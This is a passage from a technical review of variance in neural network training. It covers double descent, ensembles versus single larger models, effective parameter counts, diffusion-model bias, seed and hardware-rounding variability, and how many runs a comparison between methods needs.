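They trained five-layer CNNs on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 for 200,000 steps, without data augmentation or weight decay. In the first version, they gave each label a 20 percent chance of being replaced with a random class. The random class is the correct one a tenth of the time, so about 18 percent of the labels were wrong. They drew these errors once and used them for every network, unlike Nakkiran and colleagues in their vote of five networks. The networks therefore differed only in their starting weights, batch order and any noise added during training.

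At each width, Cheng and Spiegel trained eight networks by ordinary stochastic gradient descent. To approximate the Bayesian average, they trained eight more by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every step so that the weights keep moving among plausible settings instead of converging. It also pulls the weights towards a Gaussian prior. They discarded the first half of each run, saved the predicted probabilities ten times during the second half, and averaged them within and across runs.

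With 20 percent label noise, the average test cross-entropy of the ordinary networks peaked near the interpolation threshold, while that of the Langevin ensemble had no pronounced peak. But the first term of the bound could have contributed to the difference, so a repeat of the experiment used completely random labels. With such labels, the correct prediction is a probability of 0.1 for every class. A network whose last layer is zero makes exactly this prediction, so the first term is zero.

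On random labels, no predictor can have an expected cross-entropy below log 10 = 2.303 nats (using natural logarithms). At width 14, near the threshold, the ordinary networks had an average loss of 8.659, while the ensemble had 2.303. A loss of 8.659 corresponds to giving the actual label a probability of about 1 in 5,800. The ordinary networks had memorised random labels and made extremely confident predictions on new images.

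The ten classes here are interchangeable, so averaging the log-probabilities over all seeds and all draws of the labels would give every class the same central prediction, 0.1. The bias in Heskes's decomposition is then zero, and the excess of 6.356 nats is all variance, apart from chance differences between draws of the labels. The experiment was needed to determine how much of this variance is removed by averaging over seeds alone.

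The Langevin ensemble doesn't settle that, because it differs from the ordinary networks in both averaging and training method. The Gaussian prior acts like a penalty on large weights, and the added noise makes it harder to fit random labels exactly. In random-feature regression, a ridge penalty can remove the peak without averaging.

Averaging ordinary networks is a cleaner test, and it gave a weaker result. Cheng and Spiegel averaged the predicted probabilities of up to 64 networks at 20 percent label noise and up to 16 at 100 percent (random labels), using a slightly different architecture and step-size schedule. At 20 percent noise, averaging removed the rise in classification error between widths 8 and 10 only with 32 or more networks. At 100 percent, averaging 16 networks shrank the peak in cross-entropy, but cross-entropy still rose between widths 10 and 14.

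The remaining rise has two possible explanations. The seed-dependent variance may be so large that a sixteenth of it is still visible, in which case averaging over more seeds would remove the rise. Or the training set's main effect may itself peak near the threshold, in which case no number of seeds would be enough. This main effect stays finite in random-feature regression, but nobody has shown that it does in a CNN.

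Cheng and Spiegel list further limits. They used small networks and only eight Langevin runs per width. Doubling the number of steps or making them smaller changed the ensemble's loss by at most 0.019 nats, but they don't take this as proof that the runs had converged. They didn't measure the second or third term of their bound, and they don't know how close the bound is to the actual loss. Like Wilson and Izmailov, they never varied the training set, so their results can't distinguish a large main effect of the seed from an interaction between the seed and the training set.

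### Averaging probabilities can change the bias

The formula for averaged models assumes squared loss, for which averaging does not change the bias. For cross-entropy, this holds only if the logarithms of the probabilities are averaged, exponentiated and rescaled to sum to one. Most ensembles of classifiers, including those of Cheng and Spiegel, average the probabilities directly. Gupta and colleagues proved that this can raise or lower the bias.

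The reason is that the central prediction is a normalised geometric mean. In the earlier two-class example, a network gives class A a probability of 0.5 or 0.9 with equal chances, and the central prediction for A is 0.75. An average of two independent networks gives 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, with chances of one quarter, one half and one quarter. The corresponding odds are 1, 7/3 and 9, and their weighted geometric mean is √7, or about 2.65. This makes the ensemble's central prediction for A about 0.726, lower than the 0.75 for a single network.

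| | Single network | Average of two |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.112 | 0.057 |
| Bias if A is correct | 0.288 | 0.321 |
| Expected loss if A is correct | 0.399 | 0.378 |
| Bias if B is correct | 1.386 | 1.294 |
| Expected loss if B is correct | 1.498 | 1.351 |

Averaging made the central prediction less confident. This raises the bias where the networks tend to predict the correct class and lowers it where they tend to predict the wrong one. The expected loss falls in both cases.

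Gupta and colleagues compared averaging probabilities with averaging their logarithms in ensembles of wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Both methods reduced the variance by similar amounts. Averaging probabilities also reduced the bias, which stayed constant when they averaged logarithms, so it gave the lower loss. The drop in variance was still much larger than the drop in bias. Because they kept the training set fixed, their bias also includes the effect of that particular sample.

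The same caution applies to the gap of 6.356 nats. On a fixed set of random labels, networks that predict the same wrong class with high confidence have a large bias in this sense, and averaging their probabilities with those of networks that predict other classes reduces that bias. The gap therefore overstates how much of the loss is variance between seeds.

### One larger network instead

An ensemble of two networks has twice as many weights as either member, so one may ask whether a single network of double the size would do as well. For random-feature regression beyond the threshold and without a ridge penalty, the formulas from Adlam and Pennington's theorem give an answer. The bias and the main effect of the inputs no longer change with the number of features N, so without label noise only V_P + V_PX = b m/(N − m) matters, where m is the number of examples. With b = 0.5:

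| Features in each of two models | V_P + V_PX for their average | The same for one model of double size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1m | 2.5 | 0.42 |
| 2m | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 11m | 0.025 | 0.024 |

Close to the threshold, the larger model is far better because it is further from the peak. Far beyond the threshold, the two options perform almost equally well, because both halve the part of the variance that depends on the random features.

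Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) proved a general version in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, using a standard Gaussian approximation for the features. If one splits a fixed total number of features evenly among K models and tunes the ridge penalty for each K, the expected test error increases with K, so a single model does best. Their proof compares models whose penalties give the same bias. At equal bias, enlarging a model reduces the variance faster than adding models does.

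The theorem holds only when the penalty is tuned. Without a penalty, a single model with exactly m features has infinite error, while two models with m/2 features each have finite error. Ruben and colleagues also found that ensembles stay close to their best performance over a wider range of penalties than single models do, which helps when careful tuning isn't possible.

Ruben and colleagues tested the theorem on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 by dividing 1,024 features among different numbers of models. At the best penalty, splitting the features among more models always increased the error, but the increase became noticeable only once each model had fewer features than there were training examples. Models that small can't represent the target well, and averaging them doesn't fix this. If M is the total number of features and the size of each model grows as M^ℓ, the constants they fitted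 for CIFAR-10 imply an error proportional to about M^(−0.10ℓ). When ℓ = 1, all the growth goes into larger models, while when ℓ = 0, the ensemble only gains more members of the same size and the error eventually stops falling.

Earlier in 2024, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss reached a similar conclusion for large models in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. Ensembles and single models with the same total number of parameters performed about equally well, both in random-feature regression and in experiments with neural networks. One would expect this if increasing width and averaging reduce the same variance.

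Feature learning could change the comparison. Ruben and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which ensembles of larger deep networks did worse than ensembles of smaller ones. This can't happen in their model when the penalty is tuned. For language models, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) favours an ensemble of two models with 300 million parameters each over one model with 600 million, but most ensembles in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) had a higher loss than a single larger model.

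Averaging also works less well when the members differ only in size. Chen, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Double Descent, Ensemble Emergence, and Large Model Averaging in High-Dimensional Multimodel Prediction*, averaged linear regressions that used the same training data but different numbers of inputs. Equal weights lowered the peak but did not remove it. A member with weight w and variance V adds w²V to the variance of the average, so one member close to its threshold can account for most of that variance. Giving such members small weights removed the peak.

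### How to count parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, dispute that double descent contradicts the classical U-shaped curve. They argue that the second descent appears because the horizontal axis combines two ways of making a model larger.

Curth and colleagues' simplest case is the random-forest experiment of Belkin and colleagues. A single decision tree can't have more leaves than training examples, so Belkin and colleagues increased the number of leaves until the tree reached its full size, and then added more trees. Curth and colleagues varied the two separately. When they added leaves to a fixed number of trees, the error followed an ordinary U-shaped or steadily falling curve. Adding trees with a fixed number of leaves only lowered the error. They could move or remove the peak in the error by switching earlier from adding leaves to adding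 trees.

Random-feature regression involves a less obvious switch. Beyond N = m, the smallest-norm solution is equivalent to finding the m main directions of variation in the features and then running ordinary least squares on them. The number of fitted coefficients stays at m, and additional features only improve the directions. When Curth and colleagues fixed the number of directions below m and added features, the error again only fell. They also produced several peaks in the error by alternating between adding directions and adding features.

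To replace the raw parameter count, they use the fact that all these methods predict a weighted sum of training labels, f(x) = Σᵢ sᵢ(x) yᵢ. They define the effective number of parameters as

p = m × (average over inputs of Σᵢ sᵢ(x)²)

For k nearest neighbours, each of k labels has weight 1/k, so p = m/k. For ordinary linear regression, p equals the number of coefficients when the average is over the training inputs. Curth and colleagues average over test inputs instead. With their measure, p stops increasing at the peak and then falls, and the test error is again U-shaped when plotted against p.

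This conflicts less with the variance account than it may seem, because plotting the error against the effective number of parameters, p, largely amounts to plotting it against one part of the variance. If the weights sᵢ(x) don't depend on the labels, label noise with variance σ² gives the prediction a variance of σ² Σᵢ sᵢ(x)², so p is m/σ² times the variance from label noise. In Adlam and Pennington's model without a ridge penalty, p at new inputs is mN/(m − N) below the threshold, which is m for N = m/2 and 9m for N = 0.9m. It becomes infinite at N = m and falls as N increases further.

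Curth and colleagues suggest that the first way of enlarging a model mainly reduces bias and the second mainly reduces variance. In the forests, the reduction in variance follows almost by construction, since adding trees means averaging over more random trees. Their result counts against the claim that the second descent depends on exact interpolation, because both the second descent and the variance hump that Yang and colleagues found can occur in models that never fit their training data exactly.

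A more recent explanation for why statisticians didn't notice double descent earlier is that classical theory often measured error at the training inputs, with fresh labels. Every interpolating model predicts the original training labels at those inputs, so making the model larger can't reduce its error.

Curth and colleagues deliberately left deep networks out of their analysis. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* repeats the warning that a raw parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity for nonlinear models. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* attributes the second descent in both networks and linear models to a fall in effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in weight space that the data determine. Curth and colleagues had objected to an earlier use of a similar measure, based on the curvature of the training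 loss, because it doesn't fall beyond the threshold in linear regression. Researchers still haven't agreed on a measure of complexity to replace parameter count for deep networks.

### Diffusion models, where the bias rises again

In most of the work so far, bias falls or levels off as a model grows, as long as one averages over both the data and the starting weights. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. Training adds random noise to each image, and the network learns to predict that noise under squared loss, which is a regression problem.

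Here, however, the network sees each image many times with different noise. Urfin and colleagues solved a random-feature version of this problem with N features, m images and q noise draws per image. As N increases, the test loss starts to rise at about N = m, peaks at N = qm, and then falls. For q of 2 or more, it can settle above its earlier minimum. With q = 1, the problem is ordinary regression, and the loss falls below its earlier minimum after the peak.

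They defined bias and variance by averaging over training sets and starting weights, so their result, unlike Mei and Montanari's, isn't due to holding a source of variance fixed. The variance peaks at N = qm and then declines, as in regression. The bias falls at first, starts rising well before the variance peaks, and levels off at a high value.

The rise occurs because a large model learns a function close to the best fit to its training data. With many noise draws per image, that best fit denoises as if the training images were the only images in existence. At low noise levels, it moves any noisy input towards the closest training image. The closest image differs between training sets, which causes variance. Averaging the outputs over training sets gives a blend of many images instead of the clean version of the input, and that error is bias. A larger model only gets closer to this best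 fit, so more capacity can't remove the error. An ensemble can't either, because it leaves the bias unchanged under squared loss.

Urfin and colleagues compared the theory with U-Nets, the convolutional networks common in image generation, trained on small greyscale photographs of faces. They trained on ten separate sets of 2,048 images, with four fixed noise draws per image. The variance again fell after the peak, and the bias rose again with size. Unlike in the theory, the bias of the U-Nets also peaked before levelling off, which Urfin and colleagues do not explain. They had to estimate the bias from noisy targets, which adds a constant to the estimate at every size.

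In practice, programs draw new noise on every pass through the data, so q is typically about 2,000. The peak then lies at sizes that are hard to reach, so people see only the rise before it. With regularisation, the test loss can instead fall steadily with size. This happens in the random-feature model with the best ridge penalty for each N. It also happened in the U-Nets when Urfin and colleagues stopped training at the step with the lowest test loss, although a separate measure of image quality still showed double descent.

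## Since 2021: why two runs of the same training differ

Averaging over seeds works because networks trained on the same data disagree. But a seed usually fixes several random choices at once, so an ensemble can't show which of them causes the disagreement. To find out, experimenters held all but one choice fixed and retrained many times. Most measured the spread of a score, such as test accuracy, instead of the variance of individual predictions. Two networks with the same accuracy can be wrong about different images, so the spread of scores can miss some of their disagreement.

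### One source at a time

Summers and Dinneen trained 14-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 500 passes through the data, reaching about 90 percent test accuracy. For each source of randomness, they trained 100 networks that differed only in that source. For hardware rounding, they repeated otherwise identical training runs with the rounding randomness switched on.

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Images on which two networks disagree | Gain from averaging two networks (points) |
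|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| Batch order | 0.25 | 10.6% | 1.81 |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% | 1.83 |
| Hardware rounding | 0.22 | 10.5% | 1.76 |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% | 1.82 |

The standard deviations have errors of 0.01 to 0.02, so the rows are hard to tell apart. Drawing completely new initial weights had about the same effect as letting the hardware add numbers in a different order. A small language model showed the same pattern.

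The last row of the table suggests why. For each of these runs, Summers and Dinneen changed one randomly chosen weight to the next number the computer can store, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The accuracies of two networks that differed only in this way were 0.18 percentage points apart after the first pass through the data, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. Both networks ended at about 90 percent accuracy. Summers and Dinneen concluded that any source that changes the weights at all produces at least as much variability as this change to one weight.

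Linear classifiers didn't show this instability. A one-bit change in their initial weights never changed a test prediction. In networks with one hidden layer, the same change produced a standard deviation in accuracy of up to 0.28 percentage points. The effect also depends on the task. On MNIST, two networks whose initial weights differed by one bit disagreed on 0.30 percent of the images, compared with 0.56 percent when all sources of randomness varied.

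Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found larger differences between sources. They used 200 seeds per source on five tasks: two on images (classification and segmentation), two on text, and one predicting whether a protein fragment binds to an immune-system molecule. Bootstrap resampling of the data caused the most variance. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as batch order. They also repeated an automatic search for training settings 20 times, and the choice of settings contributed about as much variance as the initial weights.

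Their figure for the data isn't the sampling variance of earlier sections, because they tested each network on the examples its bootstrap sample had left out, so both the training set and the test set changed. On the classification tasks, the spread was close to what one would expect from the test set's limited size alone, so much of it probably reflects which examples were in the test set.

### What a single-source experiment measures

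Bouthillier and colleagues warned that the variances from single sources can't simply be added to get the total. The symmetric decomposition explains why. Suppose source A varies while all other sources, R, stay fixed. Averaged over the possible fixed values, the measured variance is

E[Var(f | R)] = Var(f) − v(R)

where v(R) is the variance that the other sources explain without A. By the subset-sum rule, v(R) contains every term that doesn't involve A. The experiment therefore measures the main effect of A plus every interaction in which A takes part. With two sources,

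variance from A alone = V_A + V_AB

variance from B alone = V_B + V_AB

These add up to the total plus V_AB, because both experiments include the interaction. With more sources, the sum counts an interaction between two sources twice, one between three sources three times, and so on. The sum therefore ranges from the total, when the sources act separately, to the total times the number of sources, when all the variance comes from an interaction of all of them. For example, if the prediction is the product of three fair coins with values +1 and −1, flipping any one alone gives the full variance, so the sum is 300 percent of the total.

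The rule holds for an average over fixed values, but most experiments use only one fixed value. In the earlier table with predictions of 4, 0, 0 and 0, changing the start gives a variance of 4 on one training set and 0 on the other. Only their average, 2, equals the main effect plus the interaction.

The same arithmetic applies to accuracy or any other score. For Summers and Dinneen's first four rows, the squared standard deviations add up to 3.2 times the variance with everything random, and the maximum for four sources is 4. If main effects are a share s of the variance, the ratio is at most s + 4(1 − s), so s can't exceed about 27 percent. Interactions would then account for at least 73 percent of the variance in accuracy. Summers and Dinneen do not draw this inference, and it is rough because of the errors in the standard deviations.

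### Image generators

*The FID Lottery* reports a similar experiment on models that generate images by flow matching. The standard score for such models is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. To compute it, a program passes 50,000 generated images and a set of real ones through a fixed image-recognition network, then compares the means and covariances of the resulting features. A lower score is better. The researchers trained 24 or 25 models for each row of this table and scored each model on ten sets of generated images:

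| What varied | Standard deviation of FID | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training noise | 0.336 | 0.113 | 59% |
| Initial weights | 0.294 | 0.086 | 45% |
| Data order | 0.221 | 0.049 | 25% |
| Sum of the three | – | 0.248 | 129% |
| All three together | 0.438 | 0.192 | 100% |

The extra 29 percent equals the two-way interactions plus twice the three-way interaction, so interactions would make up between 15 and 29 percent of the variance if the numbers were exact. But a variance estimated from 25 runs has a standard error of about 29 percent of its value. This gives the sum a standard error of roughly 44 percentage points, so these runs alone can't rule out that the sources act separately.

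A second experiment is better evidence of an interaction. The researchers combined each of ten initializations with each of 15 pairings of data order and training noise, and ranked the initializations within each pairing. The initialization with the best average came first in only five of the 15, and most initializations were among the best three in some pairings and the worst three in others.

The average rank correlation between two pairings was 0.36. A start's main effect is the same in both pairings, but its interaction differs between them. The correlation therefore roughly estimates the main effect's share of the variance between starts, leaving almost two thirds for the interaction. When the researchers instead ranked the 15 pairings for each start, the rankings agreed no better than chance, so the pairings seem to have very little main effect. Both results suggest larger interactions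 than the sum of 129 percent does, although that sum is too imprecise to contradict them.

The image generators were much less sensitive to rounding than Summers and Dinneen's classifiers. In 24 runs with identical seeds, rounding differences usually left the final weights 5 to 6 percent of their norm apart. Yet the standard deviation of FID was only 0.047, so its variance was about 1 percent of the variance with all seeds random. It isn't clear whether the model, the training method or the score explains this. FID describes a whole set of images, so it could miss differences between individual outputs.

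### When small changes matter

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied when during training a small change can send two runs apart. Their main experiments used a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10:

1. Train a network for some number of steps.
2. Make a copy and add a small random change to its weights.
3. Train both networks to the end with identical batches, identical augmentation and no random rounding.
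4. Measure how far apart they are.

They used four measures of divergence. One is the distance between the two sets of weights, θ and θ′. Another is the loss barrier, which compares the training loss L along the straight line between the two networks with the losses at its ends:

barrier = max over α of [L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)]

Here α runs from 0 to 1. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks probably lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. For the third measure, Kwok and colleagues reordered the hidden units of one network to match the other before computing the barrier, because swapping two units changes the weights but not the function the network computes. The fourth measure compares how the two networks represent the same images near the output.

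At the start of training, changing the weights by 0.01 percent of their initial scale was enough to produce a large barrier, and so was changing a single weight. After only 0.5 percent of the training steps, the same changes had much less effect. Halfway through training, only changes of about 10 percent of the initial scale produced a barrier.

Reordering the units didn't lower the barriers, so the networks had probably learned different functions rather than the same function with reordered units. Kwok and colleagues couldn't rule out that a better matching method would find an order that lowers them. Larger batches, a slower initial increase in step size, and wider, shallower networks all made training more stable. But combining a wide network with the slower increase didn't remove the barriers caused by changes made at the start of training.

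The title's comparison to chaos is loose. In a simple linearised model of an unstable system, small differences grow exponentially, but neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew that way.

Summers and Dinneen had found a longer sensitive period. When they kept the first 50 of 500 passes identical and then introduced randomness, the spread in accuracy was almost as large as with randomness from the start. The two results are compatible because Kwok and colleagues made a single change, while Summers and Dinneen kept adding randomness until the end of training. The studies also used different measures, and two networks in the same basin can still disagree about individual images.

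### From sensitivity to interactions

Suppose training is so sensitive that changing any one random choice leads to an unrelated outcome from the same range. Then knowing the initial weights doesn't help to predict the outcome unless one also knows the batch order and every other choice. The average outcome is the same for all initial weights, so their main effect is zero, and the same holds for each of the other sources. All the variance then comes from the interaction of all the sources, and varying any one of them while the others stay fixed produces the full amount. This is an inference from the experiments, and the papers don't state it.

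Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, provides the most precise numbers for checking it. Jordan trained nine-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with separate seeds for the initial weights, data order and augmentation. After 64 passes through the data, 8,000 runs that differed only in their initial weights had a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 when all three seeds varied. The data order and augmentation therefore explain at most a small share of the variance without the initial weights:

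1 − (0.158/0.160)² = 0.025

This 2.5 percent isn't significantly different from zero. Varying only the data order or only the augmentation also gave about the full variance, so almost all of it must come from interactions.

The sources overlapped less in shorter training. After a single pass, varying one source alone gave 25 to 40 percent less variance than varying all three together, so the three single-source variances add up to about twice the total. Jordan also multiplied one random initial weight by 1.001. After 128 passes, the changed and unchanged networks disagreed on 5.14 percent of the test images, almost as many as the 5.19 percent for networks trained with different seeds. In short training, the changed and unchanged networks disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5 percent, and networks with different seeds disagreed on about 8.5 percent.

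The inference covers only the random choices within training on fixed data. The training set can still have a large main effect, because averaging over seeds preserves whatever all the networks learn from it. The inference also does not apply to every model, and the image generators are exceptions.

It also doesn't confirm the explanation of double descent that comes from random-feature regression, because a large interaction can have more than one cause. In random-feature regression, the fit is a stable linear calculation, and the interaction is large because the feature matrix is nearly singular close to the interpolation threshold. In a deep network, unstable training can also produce an interaction, even far from any threshold.

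### Are some runs really better?

Jordan's main experiment used 60,000 runs at each of several training lengths. After 64 passes, test accuracy averaged 94.42 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

To test whether the highest-scoring runs had produced better networks, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of runs with the highest accuracy on one half was only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Choosing a seed by its accuracy on the first half would therefore give almost no improvement on new images.

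The same data also allow an estimate of how much true accuracy varies, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of images from the same population. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify image i. If errors on different images are uncorrelated across runs, the variance of accuracy on n images is

(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

A better network tends to make fewer errors on many images at once. These differences between networks make errors correlated across images, which raises the variance above this value. Jordan proved that the excess, multiplied by n/(n − 1), is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy.

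| Training | Standard deviation on the test set (points) | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| ImageNet, 100 passes | 0.118 | 0.034 |

Some networks really are better than others after short training, but after long training, about 95 percent of the variance in CIFAR-10 accuracy between runs comes from the limited size of the test set.

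This doesn't hold for FID. Scoring the same image generator on new sets of images gave a standard deviation of 0.137, compared with 0.438 between separately trained models. So most of the spread between models reflects real differences, at least as FID measures them.

### Why calibrated ensembles imply variance

Jordan also argues that the scatter on a finite test set is unavoidable. The argument relies on an observation, published by Yiding Jiang and colleagues in 2021, that ensembles of separately trained networks are approximately calibrated. For example, of the images that 30 to 40 percent of the networks classify as cats, about 30 to 40 percent show cats.

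Take a task with two classes, and let q be the share of networks that choose class 1 for an image. Calibration means that such an image belongs to class 1 with probability q. A randomly chosen network is then wrong with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

Whichever label is correct, the variance across runs of being right or wrong is q(1 − q), which is half the error rate. Averaging over n test images gives

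expected variance of test accuracy = error rate/(2n) + (1 − 1/n) × variance of true accuracy

The first term is positive whenever the networks make errors, even if they all have the same true accuracy. With an error rate of 10 percent and 10,000 test images, it gives a standard deviation of √(0.1/20,000), or 0.22 percentage points. Jordan tested the first term alone on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it closely predicted the measured standard deviations (R² = 0.996). For k classes, the theory gives only a lower bound on the variance, the error rate divided by nk. For the 64-pass networks, the bound corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.07 points, half the measured value.

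This also shows how networks can disagree a lot and still be equally good. If we code the two answers as 0 and 1, each error has a squared loss of 1, and the average prediction is q. Under calibration, variance between runs then makes up half of the expected error. Averaging the networks' predictions can remove that variance even if no network is better than the others.

However, the argument that variance between runs is unavoidable depends on calibration, which is only approximate. Calibration implies that two networks disagree on as many images as each gets wrong. Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 networks came close, with 10.7 percent disagreement and 10.0 percent error. Their ImageNet networks disagreed on 20.7 percent of images but got 28.1 percent wrong, and their MNIST networks disagreed on 0.56 percent but got 0.86 percent wrong. The ImageNet and MNIST networks therefore shared mistakes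 more often than calibration implies. Jordan writes that it is still largely a mystery why ensembles are calibrated at all. Errors alone don't make variance unavoidable, since a linear classifier makes errors but hardly varies between runs.

### Test data from a different population

Runs differ more when the test images come from a different population than the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet18s on ImageNet and estimated the standard deviation of their true accuracy on five test sets:

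| Test set | Standard deviation of true accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, a new sample meant to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

The last three sets differ from ImageNet by design, for instance by showing sketches instead of photographs. The variance on sketches is 58 times that on the ordinary validation images, so the claim that runs are equally good holds only for data like the training data. This result is consistent with the formula for calibrated ensembles, which includes a term for real differences in accuracy.

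Seeds that did better on one test set generally did no better on the others. Accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain sketch-like images, was modestly correlated across runs (R² = 0.14), but R² was below 0.01 for every other pair of test sets. The training data do not seem to fully determine how a network treats unfamiliar images, so this varies between runs.

Unstable training is another exception. When Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-Large on a small data set, the true accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.08 points across runs.

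### Spread and outliers across many models

A standard deviation describes the spread well if scores follow a bell curve. Coakley and Gundersen tested this with 186 experiments of 100 runs each, training image classifiers and models that forecast time series such as electricity use and weather. One seed controlled all the random choices in a run. Of the 122 resulting distributions they analysed, a statistical test rejected the bell curve for 12 of 28 from image classification and 59 of 94 from forecasting. The departures were substantial in only two of the image cases but in 37 of the forecasting cases. Forecasting models also produced more unusually bad runs, 2.8 per hundred compared with 1.0 for image classifiers.

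More training reduced the spread for image classifiers, though not steadily. For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the gap between the best and worst of 100 runs was 11.0 points after 10 passes, 1.5 after 100, 1.8 after 125 and 1.2 after 200. For Autoformer, a forecasting model, the gap tripled between the first and tenth passes, and the average error rose. Coakley and Gundersen didn't separate real differences between runs from the effect of a finite test set. Jordan's analysis suggests that much of the remaining spread in the well-trained image classifiers may not reflect differences in quality.

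They found no consistent relationship between model size and spread. *The FID Lottery* likewise found that the standard deviation stayed at about 1 to 2 percent of the average FID across four model sizes. These results are compatible with the earlier finding that the variance of predictions falls with width, because a score combines many predictions, and its spread depends on both how much each prediction varies and whether their errors are correlated.

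### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher trains methods A and B k times each and compares their average accuracies. Bouthillier and colleagues give the smallest observed difference that would count as evidence at the 5 percent level:

1.645 × √((σ_A² + σ_B²)/k)

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations between runs. If both are 0.15 points, as in Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiment, and k is 5, the observed difference must be at least 0.16 points. With 13 runs of each method, 0.1 points is enough.

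But if the true difference is 0.1 points, the observed one will fall below 0.1 about half the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference δ, the standard calculation is

k = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (σ_A² + σ_B²)/δ²

For a difference of δ = 0.1 points, this is 6.18 × 0.045/0.01 = 27.8, so each method needs 28 runs. A difference of 0.05 points requires 112 runs per method, and a difference of 0.3 points requires four.

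A statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore suggest also estimating how often A beats B in a single pair of runs, and propose a threshold of 75 percent. In this example, A would win about 68 percent of the time if scores follow a bell curve, so even a well-established difference of 0.1 points would fall short. In their simulations with 50 runs, this test missed about 30 percent of meaningful improvements, while comparing a single run of each method missed about 75 percent.

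More seeds can't make up for choices that never change. If all k runs share the same data split and training settings, their scores have some correlation ρ, and the variance of their average is

σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) ρσ²

As k grows, this approaches ρσ², the variance due to the shared choices alone. Bouthillier and colleagues found that 100 runs varying only the initial weights never gave a more precise estimate than about two runs of the full procedure, with a new data split and a new search for settings each time. Varying everything except the search was as precise as 2 to 100 full runs, depending on the task, and took 21 hours of computing instead of 1,070.

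The test set limits the comparison in a similar way. Suppose one computes, for each image, the share of runs that misclassify it under A and under B, and the difference between the two shares has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across images. With 10,000 test images, the estimated gap between the methods then has a standard error of 0.1 points, however many networks one trains. From the 28 runs in the example, one can conclude that A is better on those images, but not that it would be better on a new set.

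For image generators, *The FID Lottery* gives a 95 percent interval of about ±0.0254 × FID/√N for the average of N trained models. At an FID of 15, the interval for a single model is ±0.38, although published methods often differ by only 0.1. The formula implies that narrowing the interval to ±0.1 takes 15 models, though the paper recommends 25. Estimating the difference between two methods with the same precision takes about 30 models of each. Generating more images from one trained model doesn't help much, because most of the variance is between models. With the largest model, the best seed achieved a score in one million steps that the worst seed took two million steps to reach, so a single run could make an unchanged method look twice as fast.

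## Since 2019: theory for networks that learn features and for gradient noise

In ordinary training, the hidden layers change and small batches add noise to stochastic gradient descent. The random-feature theory of 2020 leaves out both. Theorists have since worked out how each affects some of the variance, though mostly away from the interpolation threshold.

### The same decline with width in both regimes

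Rescaling a network's output controls how much its hidden layers change. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, trained functions of the form

F(x) = α[f(x, θ) − f(x, θ₀)]

where f is an ordinary network, θ₀ its starting weights and α the output factor that d'Ascoli and colleagues also varied. A large α keeps the network in the lazy regime, because a slight change in f is enough to fit the labels. If α is small, f has to change much more, and the hidden layers learn features. Subtracting the starting output removes the randomness that the network has before training.

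A network with h units per layer changes from one regime to the other at around α = 1/√h. The product α√h therefore determines the regime, and a network with a fixed α becomes lazier as it gets wider.

In the main experiments, networks with three hidden layers learned from 10,000 images to sort ten kinds of clothing into two groups. Geiger and colleagues trained 20 networks per setting on the same images with very small full-batch steps, so only the starting weights differed. They found that the variance of the outputs fell as 1/h, where h is the network's width, in both the lazy and feature-learning regimes. They used 1,000 images for this measurement because lazy networks trained on 10,000 images reached the 1/h rate only at larger widths.

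The earlier N^(−1/4) argument for fluctuations gives the same rate, but it relies on a nearly constant kernel, which a feature-learning network doesn't have. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the rate holds in the feature-learning regime because the output is close to an average over h nearly independent units, and the variance of such an average falls as 1/h.

When α√h was fixed, the test error of the 20-network average hardly changed with width. This supports the earlier suggestion that ensembles of networks just above the threshold did slightly better than ensembles of wider ones because of feature learning. The experiments behind that suggestion kept α fixed, so α√h grew with width. One of them used MNIST images reduced to ten numbers each, and on these data feature learning gives a slightly lower error than lazy training.

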